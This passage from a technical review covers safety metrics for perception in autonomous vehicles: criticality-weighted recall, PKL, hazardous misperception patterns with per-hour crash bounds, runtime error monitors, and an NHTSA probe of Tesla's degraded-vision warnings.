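Suppose the limits are 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for closest approach and 8 seconds for the time until closest approach. A car 15 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds scores 0.75 on each part, so its weight is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98. If the car is moving away, the model sets κ_r and κ_t to zero, and the weight is 0.75. In one scene scored with these limits, a camera-based detector missed cars with weights of 0.98, 0.89 and 0.60, and several distant cars with a weight of zero.

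The weights replace the usual counts in recall and precision. Let κ be an object's weight calculated from its true position and velocity, and κ′ the weight calculated from the detector's estimates. Then

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ over the real objects found / Σ κ over all real objects

reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ over the real objects found / Σ κ′ over all output boxes.

Weighted recall and weighted precision both have a maximum of 1. Weighted recall falls most when the detector misses a critical object. Weighted precision falls most when the detector reports a nonexistent object close to the vehicle or on a collision course, which could cause needless braking.

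Suppose a scene contains ten objects and the detector's estimates are exact. One object is in the vehicle's path and has a weight of 1.0. The other nine each have a weight of 0.1, as would a car that is about 28 metres away and receding. The total weight is 1.9.

| The detector misses | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| The object in the path | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 |
| One of the other nine | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1.8/1.9 = 0.95 |

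The result depends on the estimates being exact. If the detector misses the object in the path but overestimates the other nine weights as 0.2 each, weighted recall is 1.8/1.9 = 0.95, the same as if it had missed a harmless object instead. Weighted precision falls to 0.5, so an evaluator who reads both numbers would notice a problem. Using the true weights throughout would be simpler for a safety case.

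A dangerous miss also lowers weighted recall less in crowded scenes. With 40 harmless objects instead of nine, a detector that misses only the object in the vehicle's path still has a weighted recall of 4.0/5.0 = 0.80.

### Detector rankings and hand-set limits

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on the cars in 150 nuScenes sequences, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. For each combination, they ranked the detectors by weighted average precision and compared that ranking with the one from ordinary average precision. The two rankings differed in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the real car to count, and in 1,425 when it had to be within four metres.

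Most of the detectors already had similar scores, though. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), gives scores for some of the combinations that changed the ranking most. In one, the detector with the best ordinary average precision (0.889) had a weighted score of 0.926. Another detector, with an ordinary average precision of 0.886, overtook it with a weighted score of 0.929. A difference that small might reverse on a different set of streets. The two camera-based detectors stayed well behind the seven LiDAR detectors in that combination.

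The limits are a bigger problem. The formula gives an object a high weight if any of its three scores is high, so a limit of 20 metres for the closest distance makes ordinary traffic look critical. A parked car that the vehicle will pass three metres to the side has a κ_r of 1 − (3/20)² = 0.98, so its total weight is at least that high, however far ahead it is. A row of parked cars would count almost as much as the same number of cars on a collision course. Lowering the limit to five metres reduces κ_r to 0.64. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the limits should come from the requirements of the application, and that the weights are not probabilities.

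### Where the two measures disagree

In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared the criticality model with PKL on single frames from nuScenes. They used SSN, a LiDAR detector, and combined weighted precision and recall into a weighted F1 score. In some frames they removed up to three correct car detections, and in others they added up to three false ones near the vehicle. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures, where 1 would mean they put the frames in the same order.

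| Frames | All frames | At most 8 objects | At most 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detections | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Cars removed | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| False cars added | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

PKL and the weighted F1 score both became worse as the number of inserted errors grew, but they often ranked different frames as worst. Their agreement was highest for missed cars in nearly empty scenes. PKL was more sensitive to false cars, and the weighted F1 score to missed ones. PKL gives a single number for both kinds of error, so it can't show whether a detector is more likely to cause a collision or an unnecessary stop.

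Higher F1 scores and lower PKL scores are better. The two measures can give very different results, as in one scene where the vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. A second detector, PointPillars, reported two false cars almost directly ahead.

| Detections | PointPillars: weighted F1 | PointPillars: PKL | SSN: weighted F1 | SSN: PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 3.67 |
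| One false car added | 0.63 | 20.74 | 0.85 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.56 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 3.31 |

On the original detections, SSN scores better than PointPillars on weighted F1 but worse on PKL. When Rønnestad and colleagues removed the nearest car from SSN's output, its weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but its PKL improved slightly because the planned motion moved closer to the plan based on the true objects. A manufacturer who relied on PKL alone would count missing the nearest car in this frame as an improvement.

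### A change of plan is not the same as harm

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that PKL measures how much the planned motion changes, regardless of the consequences. A falsely detected traffic cone can cause a long, harmless detour, while an error that barely shifts the path can make the car hit a real one. They propose comparing how strongly the planner prefers the best action given the true objects with how strongly it prefers that action given the detected ones. Across 258 pairs of scenes, ten human drivers agreed with this measure over PKL 61 percent of the time, a modest advantage.

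They also dispute that the nearest miss is always the worst. In their example, a car travelling at 14 m/s needs about 30 metres to stop. It will hit a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead even if the detector finds it, but missing one at 30 metres causes a collision that the car could just have avoided. Harder braking shortens the stopping distance to about 20 metres, so the miss at 20 metres becomes the critical one. This is a good argument against weighting misses by distance alone, but the nearer miss still matters when the car can't stop in time, because braking would reduce the impact speed.

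A planner-based score is therefore comparable only with scores from the same planner, a limit that Li and Yang acknowledge for their own measure. Philion and colleagues don't claim that their planner is perfect, and the position it rated most likely for the car was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. It also learned from recorded human driving, in which emergencies are rare. A manufacturer would have to use the vehicle's own planner and repeat the evaluation whenever that planner changed.

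Even then, PKL compares plans without carrying them out. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained two planners on synthetic dangerous scenes. In a simulation where the planner's actions affect what happens next, one planner's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent, but the benefit differed between the two. Better predicted paths did not necessarily bring an equal gain in safety.

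### Weighting the misses of an OOD detector

The criticality weight doesn't depend on an object's class, so an evaluator can also calculate it for an unknown object. Each unknown object that the OOD detector fails to flag then counts by its weight, whether the object detector gave it a wrong label or no box at all:

weighted unknown recall = Σ κ over flagged unknown objects / Σ κ over all unknown objects.

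In the earlier example with ten unknown objects, the OOD detector flagged four, for an unknown recall of 40 percent. Suppose one of the ten is lying in the lane and is given a weight of 1.0, and the other nine 0.1 each. If the object in the lane is among the four flagged, weighted unknown recall is 1.3/1.9, or 68 percent. If it isn't, weighted recall is 0.4/1.9, or 21 percent.

PKL would score a mislabelled object differently from an undetected one. Its planner receives outlines without class labels, so labelling a moose as a car doesn't affect the score if the box is in the right place. An unknown object without a box changes the plan as much as any other missing object of that size. Ignoring class is sensible if the vehicle would brake for either a moose or a car, but it also means the planner can't allow for a moose moving differently from a car.

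The obstacle photographs in the previous benchmarks are single images, so they can't be used to calculate an object's velocity. Driving datasets such as nuScenes include positions and velocities, but mostly for classes that detectors are already trained to recognize. One solution would be to leave a class such as road barriers out of training and treat it as unknown in testing.

### Braking effort and severity

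Newer measures express the danger in physical units. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking that it would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (s − v × t)),

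where v is the closing speed, s the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an object 30 metres ahead requires 1.9 m/s², and one 15 metres ahead requires 4.2 m/s². They call a miss critical from 4 m/s².

In tests of three detection systems on nuScenes and another driving collection, 65 to 93 percent of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds. For one system, 919 of 3,865 missed cars in nuScenes were critical. But about 90 percent of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. The formula only considers motion along the road, and a separate check decides whether a collision is possible. That check allows for any moderate acceleration or steering over five seconds and ignores lanes, so it counts cars on the opposite side of the road as possible collisions.

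The three systems had 2,946 critical misses in nuScenes under this check, but 47 under a stricter one that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle. The stricter check can overlook collisions that result from a later manoeuvre, so the true number could be higher than 47. The count can't support a safety claim by itself, because one design choice changes it by a factor of 63. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth examining rather than for certification.

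None of these weights includes the severity of a collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020, reposted in 2025) does include it. In the 2025 version, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false boxes but scores zero because it misses a cyclist whom a collision would probably kill. *EPSM* (2025) also combines an object's criticality with the severity of a possible collision.

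It is also hard to test whether any such measure picks out the right objects. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tests six existing measures on 5.5 million labelled objects in simulated traffic with accidents. The best had an F1 score of 0.35. Of the objects flagged by the familiar time-to-collision measure, 99 percent were critical, but it found only 8 percent of all critical objects and 3 percent of critical pedestrians. A classifier trained on the labels reached an F1 score of 0.94. However, there is no standard definition of a critical object, and one of the two labelling methods combines three existing measures. The researchers also tuned the classifier's threshold on the test data. The 0.94 therefore shows agreement with the chosen labels more than an ability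 to recognise danger.

### Weights without frequencies

Like the braking and runway tests, PKL and the criticality model don't estimate how often dangerous situations arise. As Rønnestad and colleagues mention, the makers of nuScenes selected its scenes by hand to include dense traffic, rare objects and potential dangers, so an average over those scenes doesn't describe an ordinary hour of driving.

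To get an hourly rate, engineers would have to specify which sequences of errors are dangerous in which situations (hazardous misperception patterns) and measure how often those situations occur.

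## From a crash limit to missed hazardous errors per hour

A safety case sets a limit on crashes or injuries per hour or kilometre of driving, while perception tests measure error rates per image, box or object. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published safety cases and found that they did not connect the two. One template it discusses includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

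### Where hourly targets come from

The best-known hourly limits for vehicles are in ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics. It grades each safety goal from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how well the people involved could avert it. Random hardware failures should violate a grade D goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 100 million hours. The target for grade C is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the standard recommends the same figure for grade B.

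These limits suit parts that wear out or break by chance. Engineers know from large numbers of identical chips roughly how many will fail in a given time, and two independent chips rarely fail at the same moment. A trained model gives a wrong answer whenever it receives certain inputs, so its errors depend on what the car encounters rather than on how long the car has been running. Every car with the same model may fail to recognise the same overturned truck, and a second copy of the model in the same car would fail too. ISO 26262 calls such flaws systematic faults and prescribes development methods for avoiding them, but it doesn't set an hourly rate for them.

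The hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies to violations of a safety goal, and most wrong outputs don't lead to one. If the limit applied to every wrong output, a detector processing ten images a second would be allowed one error in 3.6 trillion images, and no object detector comes near that. Someone has to work out which errors lead to violations before comparing a detector with any hourly figure.

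ISO 21448, the standard that covers a model's ordinary errors, leaves the acceptance criterion to the manufacturer. Suppose human drivers on a shuttle's route injure someone once every 2 million kilometres (an invented figure). At an average speed of 20 km/h, that is once in 100,000 hours. To halve that rate, the manufacturer would set a limit of one injury in 200,000 hours. If it allows perception errors to cause a tenth of those injuries, their limit is one in 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The manufacturer has to defend the choice of human drivers for comparison, the kinds of injury that count and the share given to perception.

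### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso propose the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which links such a limit to the performance of a perception component. Its basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would make the vehicle behave dangerously in it.

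Their example is a vehicle waiting to turn left at a junction. If it starts to turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop, the two will collide. The vehicle might do this because its object detector missed the car in several successive frames or misjudged the car's position or speed. One missed frame may make no difference. Engineers use analysis and simulation to find which sequences of errors would make the vehicle start the turn, and those sequences define the pattern.

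The crash probability for a pattern is the product of three factors:

- Exposure is how often the driving situation occurs.
- The misperception rate is the probability that a sequence of errors in the pattern occurs in that situation.
- The crash rate is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash.

Suppose the vehicle faces this kind of left turn five times an hour, the pattern's errors occur in one turn in 100,000, and half of the error sequences the pattern covers are harmless, so the crash rate is 0.5. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.000025 crashes an hour, or one in 40,000 hours. A stricter definition of the pattern that left out the harmless sequences would raise the crash rate to 1 but lower the misperception rate to match. Salay and colleagues allow engineers to set the crash rate to 1 under either definition, which can only overstate the risk.

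The bounds for all the patterns, plus a bound for everything the patterns don't cover, must add up to no more than the limit for perception. A manufacturer can therefore allow more risk in left turns if the vehicle's risk is lower elsewhere. Engineers can run the same argument separately for different crash severities. A fast oncoming car, for example, would make the collision worse, and fewer missed frames might be enough to cause it.

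The remainder is hard to bound because it consists of situations that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of the situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6 percent. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human crashes also applies to automated vehicles, which is doubtful for unfamiliar objects. A person seldom fails to recognize an overturned truck in daylight and drives into it, so human crash records provide little evidence of how often a trained model would.

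### Splitting the misperception rate by conditions

The errors in a pattern should be rare in most driving, which makes it difficult to measure their rate directly. ISCaP therefore splits each situation by conditions that affect perception but not the way the vehicle moves, such as lighting or the colour of the car ahead. The misperception rate is then

Σ P(errors | situation, condition j) × P(condition j | situation),

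summed over conditions that don't overlap and together cover every case.

For the left turn, suppose rain falls during 10 percent of turns, and the dangerous errors occur in one of every 10,000 rainy turns and one of every million dry turns. The misperception rate is 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000109, and rain accounts for 92 percent of it. An engineer can get the frequency of rain from weather records without driving the vehicle. But rain may be related to the driving situation. Salay and colleagues point out that rain or snow is more likely when the road is slippery, so a pattern that involves poor grip needs its own estimate of how often the weather is bad.

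The last step connects sequences of errors with the single frames on which engineers test an object detector. This connection can vary with conditions. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat position errors in successive frames as independent when they occur in rain. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects the sensor's signal badly, the error will persist from frame to frame. An object detector with the same per-frame error rate in both conditions would be much more dangerous with the badly reflecting car.

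Retraining the object detector changes only the per-frame error rates. The list of patterns, their exposure and the test images can stay the same, so engineers don't have to rebuild the whole argument after every update.

### A case study with a stopped car

The detailed case study uses a different pattern, in which the vehicle approaches a stopped car. The object detector is PointPillars, which processes ten LiDAR frames a second. The test data come from KITTI, which was recorded in and around Karlsruhe. The assumed conditions are clear summer days in a small city with a speed limit of 40 km/h.

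A tracking program keeps track of the stopped car and drops it only after nine consecutive missed frames. The vehicle starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the car. In the worst case, the tracker drops the car when the vehicle is 19.65 metres away and has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the vehicle then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, its hardest braking will barely stop it in time. That takes five frames at ten frames a second. Including the nine frames before the tracker drops the car, the object detector has to miss the car 14 times before the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

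The whole approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the probability of missing the car in one frame and misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55.

Salay and colleagues measured p on KITTI frames with a car ahead, separately for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. The formula they print for this measurement appears to contain a slip, because it counts the frames without the error. PointPillars would then score about 0.95. The case study evidently uses the complement, the share of frames in which PointPillars missed the car. To allow for chance, the researchers added a margin of

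2.58 × √(p(1 − p)/N),

where N is the number of frames, to get an upper bound at 99 percent confidence.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which PointPillars missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

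Weighting the two bounds by the shares in the last row gives a misperception rate of at most 0.0000998, or about one in 10,000 approaches. The researchers assumed that every misperception causes a crash and that a stopped car is waiting at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 0.22 percent of frames end an approach. Multiplying this share by the misperception rate gives an upper bound on the crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

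Salay and colleagues give the figure per frame and set no limit to compare it with. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. No manufacturer could accept that rate, but it is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions, and the true rate may be far lower.

### How much the result depends on 67 frames

Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the bound, although PointPillars missed the car slightly less often in them. Their contribution is large because only 67 frames were crowded, which makes the margin wide. With the measured error rates and no margins, the same calculation gives one crash in about 21,000 hours.

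The margin may still be too small. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider suitable for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy also depends on the number of errors, and PointPillars missed the car in only three of the 67 crowded frames. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 15.4 percent instead of 11.0. The probability of 14 misses in a crowded approach then rises from 0.002 to 0.037, and the bound on crashes becomes about one every eight hours.

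The approximation fails when a test finds no errors. If p is zero, the margin is also zero, so an object detector that made no mistakes in 67 frames would appear perfect, even though the exact upper bound on its error rate is 7.6 percent. This matters most for rare conditions, where a small test can easily contain no errors, and engineers who follow the printed formula would then enter a risk of zero.

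The independence of successive frames is a bigger assumption than any of these. If p fell from 5.2 to 3.8 percent, the calculated crash rate without margins would drop from one in 21,000 hours to about one in a million hours. Such a small improvement in a detector is unlikely to make a car nearly 50 times safer. The formula gives this result because it assumes that a crash requires 14 independent errors.

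An object detector that misses a car in one frame will often miss it in the next. Salay and colleagues say that treating misses in successive frames as independent suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the object detector may miss in every frame after the first miss. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that PointPillars never detects it. The misperception rate is then at least 0.001, ten times the bound in the case study. A vehicle that encounters 80 stopped cars an hour would hit one about every 12.5 hours.

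However, the case study overstates the danger in one respect. It counts any 14 misses as dangerous, even if they are spread over the whole approach and the tracker never loses the car. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 11 percent, 14 in a row would happen in only about one in 700 billion approaches. Long runs of misses therefore come mostly from cars or conditions that the object detector can't handle, which the independent model leaves out. These are also the cases where an OOD detector could be useful.

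### Adding a monitor to the calculation

A monitor adds another factor. The hourly rate of hazardous errors that get past it is

encounters per hour × probability of a hazardous perception error × probability that the monitor misses the error.

Here is an invented example. A vehicle meets one unknown obstacle in its path every 1,000 hours. Its perception model makes a hazardous error in 40 percent of these encounters, and the monitor misses 20 percent of the errors. The result is

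0.001 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.00008 missed hazardous errors an hour,

or one in 12,500 hours. In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive for one hour a day, this would happen about four times every five days.

Each probability in the formula applies to a whole encounter, whereas benchmarks usually score single images. Suppose the monitor misses 20 percent of images of unknown obstacles, and a vehicle captures 30 images of an obstacle before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the monitor will almost certainly flag at least one of the 30. If it instead flags every image of four obstacles in five and no image of the fifth, it misses 20 percent of encounters. Both cases give the same image-level result, so an engineer can tell them apart only by testing on sequences.

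The monitor's miss rate also has to be the rate for encounters in which perception fails. Suppose the vehicle meets 100 unknown obstacles, perception fails on 40 of them, and the monitor misses 20 of the 100. If all 20 are among the 40, the monitor misses half of the hazardous errors, and the rate of missed hazardous errors rises to one in 5,000 hours. This overlap is plausible when the monitor relies on the same network as the object detector, because both may mistake the same obstacle for empty road. If none of the 20 is among the 40, the monitor misses no hazardous errors.

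The rate of missed errors depends as much on how often the vehicle encounters unknown obstacles as on the monitor's miss rate. If encounters happen once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the rate of missed errors is ten times higher, and the monitor's miss rate would have to fall from 20 to 2 percent to offset the increase. A manufacturer can only learn how often encounters occur from driving data.

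False alarms also need an hourly rate. At ten frames a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. An engineer might reduce this number by requiring three flags in a row before the vehicle reacts. If frames were independent, this would leave 36,000 × 0.05³ = 4.5 false alarms an hour. But a low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession. If the 1,800 flagged frames came in runs of ten, there would be 180 runs an hour, and all of them would pass the three-flag test.

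The rule also delays detection, because the third flag comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 108 km/h travels six metres in that time. And if the monitor flags a real obstacle only now and then, it may never produce three flags in a row. An engineer who uses such a rule therefore has to measure the miss rate again with the rule in place.

Even 4.5 false alarms an hour would be far too many if each one triggered hard braking. Over 1,000 hours, the vehicle in this example would brake unnecessarily 4,500 times, and the monitor would catch 0.32 hazardous errors on average, or about 14,000 false alarms for each hazardous error caught. A milder response, such as slowing down slightly, might make more false alarms tolerable, but it would also prevent fewer crashes.

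### A fuzzy monitor for the stopped car

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor for the stopped-car pattern and tested it with a camera-based object detector, YOLOv5, on street scenes from BDD100K. The monitor uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. It uses the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast to predict whether YOLOv5 will miss an object. The rules' main advantage for a safety case is that people can read them. Training produced ten groups of conditions, and the rules classified two as unreliable. A typical example from one of these two was a very dark image of a city street on a clear night. The researchers excluded both groups from the operational design domain (ODD).

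They then filled in the ISCaP template for the remaining conditions. They multiplied a misperception rate of 0.232 by the same exposure of 0.0022 and a crash rate of 1, and got 0.00051 per frame. At ten frames a second, this would be about 18 crashes an hour, about 2,300 times the bound for PointPillars. Much of the difference is because the calculation treats one missed frame as a crash, although the researchers assume the same tracker and the same 14 missed frames. The argument's structure is in place, but the result can't be used as a safety claim without the step from frames to sequences.

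The researchers scored the monitor by Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, first for every image with a missed object, then only for images where YOLOv5 missed a car in a marked region ahead. They compared it with other trained monitors and with one that raises flags at random.

| Monitor | All misses: Safety Gain | All misses: Residual Hazard | All misses: Availability Cost | Hazardous misses: Safety Gain | Hazardous misses: Residual Hazard | Hazardous misses: Availability Cost |
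|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Random flags | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

The fuzzy monitor caught about 4 percent of images with errors and none of those with a hazardous error. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability, and attribute the low Safety Gain to how little hazard was left inside the restricted ODD. Hazardous misses were indeed rare, with only 11 to 13 in the test. But in the hourly formula, the monitor's miss rate for this pattern would be 100 percent, so the vehicle would be no safer with it than without it. Its Availability Cost is low only because it seldom raises a flag.

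The neural network caught about 85 percent of the hazardous misses but also flagged 77 percent of the other images. That is only slightly better than flagging images at random, and no vehicle could operate with so many false alarms.

The comparison between monitors is also doubtful. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images. When all misses are counted, the total is 0.40 for random flags, 0.41 for the fuzzy rules and the decision tree, and 0.47 for the neural network, so the researchers may have scored the monitors on different sets of images. The random monitor also seems to have flagged 51 percent of the images with errors and 39 percent of those without, a difference that random flagging would almost never produce in a test with thousands of images. The zero for hazardous misses doesn't depend on these comparisons.

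### Weighting error rates by situation

ISCaP needs the error rate for each condition and how often that condition occurs. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a way to estimate both from field data and keep updating the estimates. A manufacturer could collect the data by running the perception model in shadow mode, where the vehicle records the model's outputs without acting on them.

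CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, such as clear daytime or fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps separate counts of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2),

where a is the rate that engineers would assume before seeing any data. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The overall success rate is the average over all situations, weighted by how often each one occurs.

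If the vehicle isn't sure which situation it is in, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possible situations by probability. For example, if one situation has a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a YOLOv12 object detector and the people in 10,000 images from BDD100K, with a set to 0.5.

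| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If a tenth of the people a riverside shuttle met were in such fog and the rest in clear daylight, its recall would be 0.9 × 0.650 + 0.1 × 0.250 = 0.61, and fog would account for 19 percent of the missed people. A manufacturer could use this breakdown to exclude fog at dawn from the ODD or to collect more test data in those conditions first, as Herd and colleagues suggest.

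Weighting the situations left the overall estimate in their test at 0.653, because the weights came from the same images as the counts. It raised the reported uncertainty 21-fold, because the weighted version accounts for how little data some situations have. Weighting would benefit the estimate itself when the weights describe a real route instead of a dataset.

Very small counts remain a problem. The test contained only one truck in fog at night, and YOLOv12 missed it. CUBICS estimates a recall of 0.33 for this situation, but most of that comes from the assumed value of 0.5. Herd and colleagues prefer this to reporting a recall of zero from one case, and the uncertainty of 0.67 is a clear sign that the estimate rests on little evidence. Misidentified situations can also hide a weakness. When the researchers deliberately assigned evidence from clear days to fog at dawn, the estimate for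 fog rose, visibly so even when the share of misassigned evidence was small.

The method assumes that each detection within a situation is an independent trial with about the same chance of success. People in the same image share the same light and fog, so 22 people may amount to fewer than 22 independent trials. The rates are also per person in an image, so to get an hourly rate of hazardous errors, an engineer would have to replace "person missed" with a hazardous misperception pattern and count encounters instead of people.

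Herd and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a complete statistical argument for a whole vehicle. They point out that current safety cases use numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest, and they intend CUBICS for the former. Salay and colleagues want every step between the test results and the crash limit to be a mathematical deduction. The stopped-car case study partly supports both positions. The deduction shows that 67 frames determine most of the result, which a qualitative argument might well have hidden. But it also produces a figure that looks precise even though it changes by a factor of thousands depending on the margin chosen.

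### An investigation into undetected poor visibility

Regulators have begun to ask for some of the same quantities. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver assistance system that requires human supervision. The agency is examining whether the system's monitor for degraded vision detects glare, fog and airborne dust and warns the driver in time. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to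 under-reporting of crashes. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative stage. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, the monitor's thresholds, and its counts of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct acceptances. It also asked whether changes made to reduce false alarms had increased misses. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its 24 answers, including the one on that trade-off.

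## Keeping an error limit at a fixed threshold: a LiDAR detector at long range and in rain

An hourly error rate depends on how a monitor performs at the threshold the vehicle uses. That performance can change in rain or when objects are farther away, even if the threshold stays the same. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a limit on errors still held after such changes. They used LiDAR car detectors with a monitor that rejects individual detections rather than whole images.

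The limit applies to wrong detections among those the monitor accepts. A wrong detection can make a vehicle brake for a car that isn't there or misjudge the position of a real one. For each frame, Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong, counting a frame with no accepted detections as zero. They average this share over all frames and call the result the false acceptance proportion.

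Suppose one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, and another has a single accepted detection, which is wrong. The false acceptance proportion is the average of the two frames' error shares, 10 and 100 percent, which is 55 percent, although only 2 of the 11 accepted detections, or 18 percent, are wrong.

### Four networks and two uncertainty scores

Patel and Jung built two ensembles, one for KITTI and one for nuScenes, each from four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting values. Each ensemble reports a car only if at least three of its four networks predict overlapping boxes for it, and it averages those boxes.

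Each detection gets two uncertainty scores:

- The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average IoU between pairs of the networks' boxes. If three boxes overlap with IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the indicator is 0.3.
- The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence of all four networks, and a network that draws no box counts as zero. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 give an indicator of 0.4.

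The monitor uses one of these scores at a time and rejects a detection if its score is above the threshold. A detection counts as correct if it matches a labelled car with an IoU of at least 0.5.

### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

The simplest way to set the threshold would be to try many values on recorded data and keep the loosest one that meets the limit. But among many candidates, one may meet the limit by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a method that controls this risk. Patel and Jung apply it as follows:

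1. They fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance, using data they don't use again.
2. They start with the strictest candidate and calculate its false acceptance proportion on a separate set of frames.
3. They calculate a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of seeing a result this good if the true proportion were above the limit.
4. If the p-value is at most 5 percent, the candidate passes and they move on to the next, looser one.
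5. They stop at the first candidate that fails and use the last one that passed.

With a limit of 1 percent and 1,000 frames, an observed proportion of 0.2 percent gives a p-value of about 0.007 and passes. An observed proportion of 0.5 percent fails, even though it is half the limit, because its p-value is about 0.18.

The fixed order keeps the overall risk at 5 percent. The procedure can choose a threshold that breaks the limit only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the networks work or how their scores are distributed.

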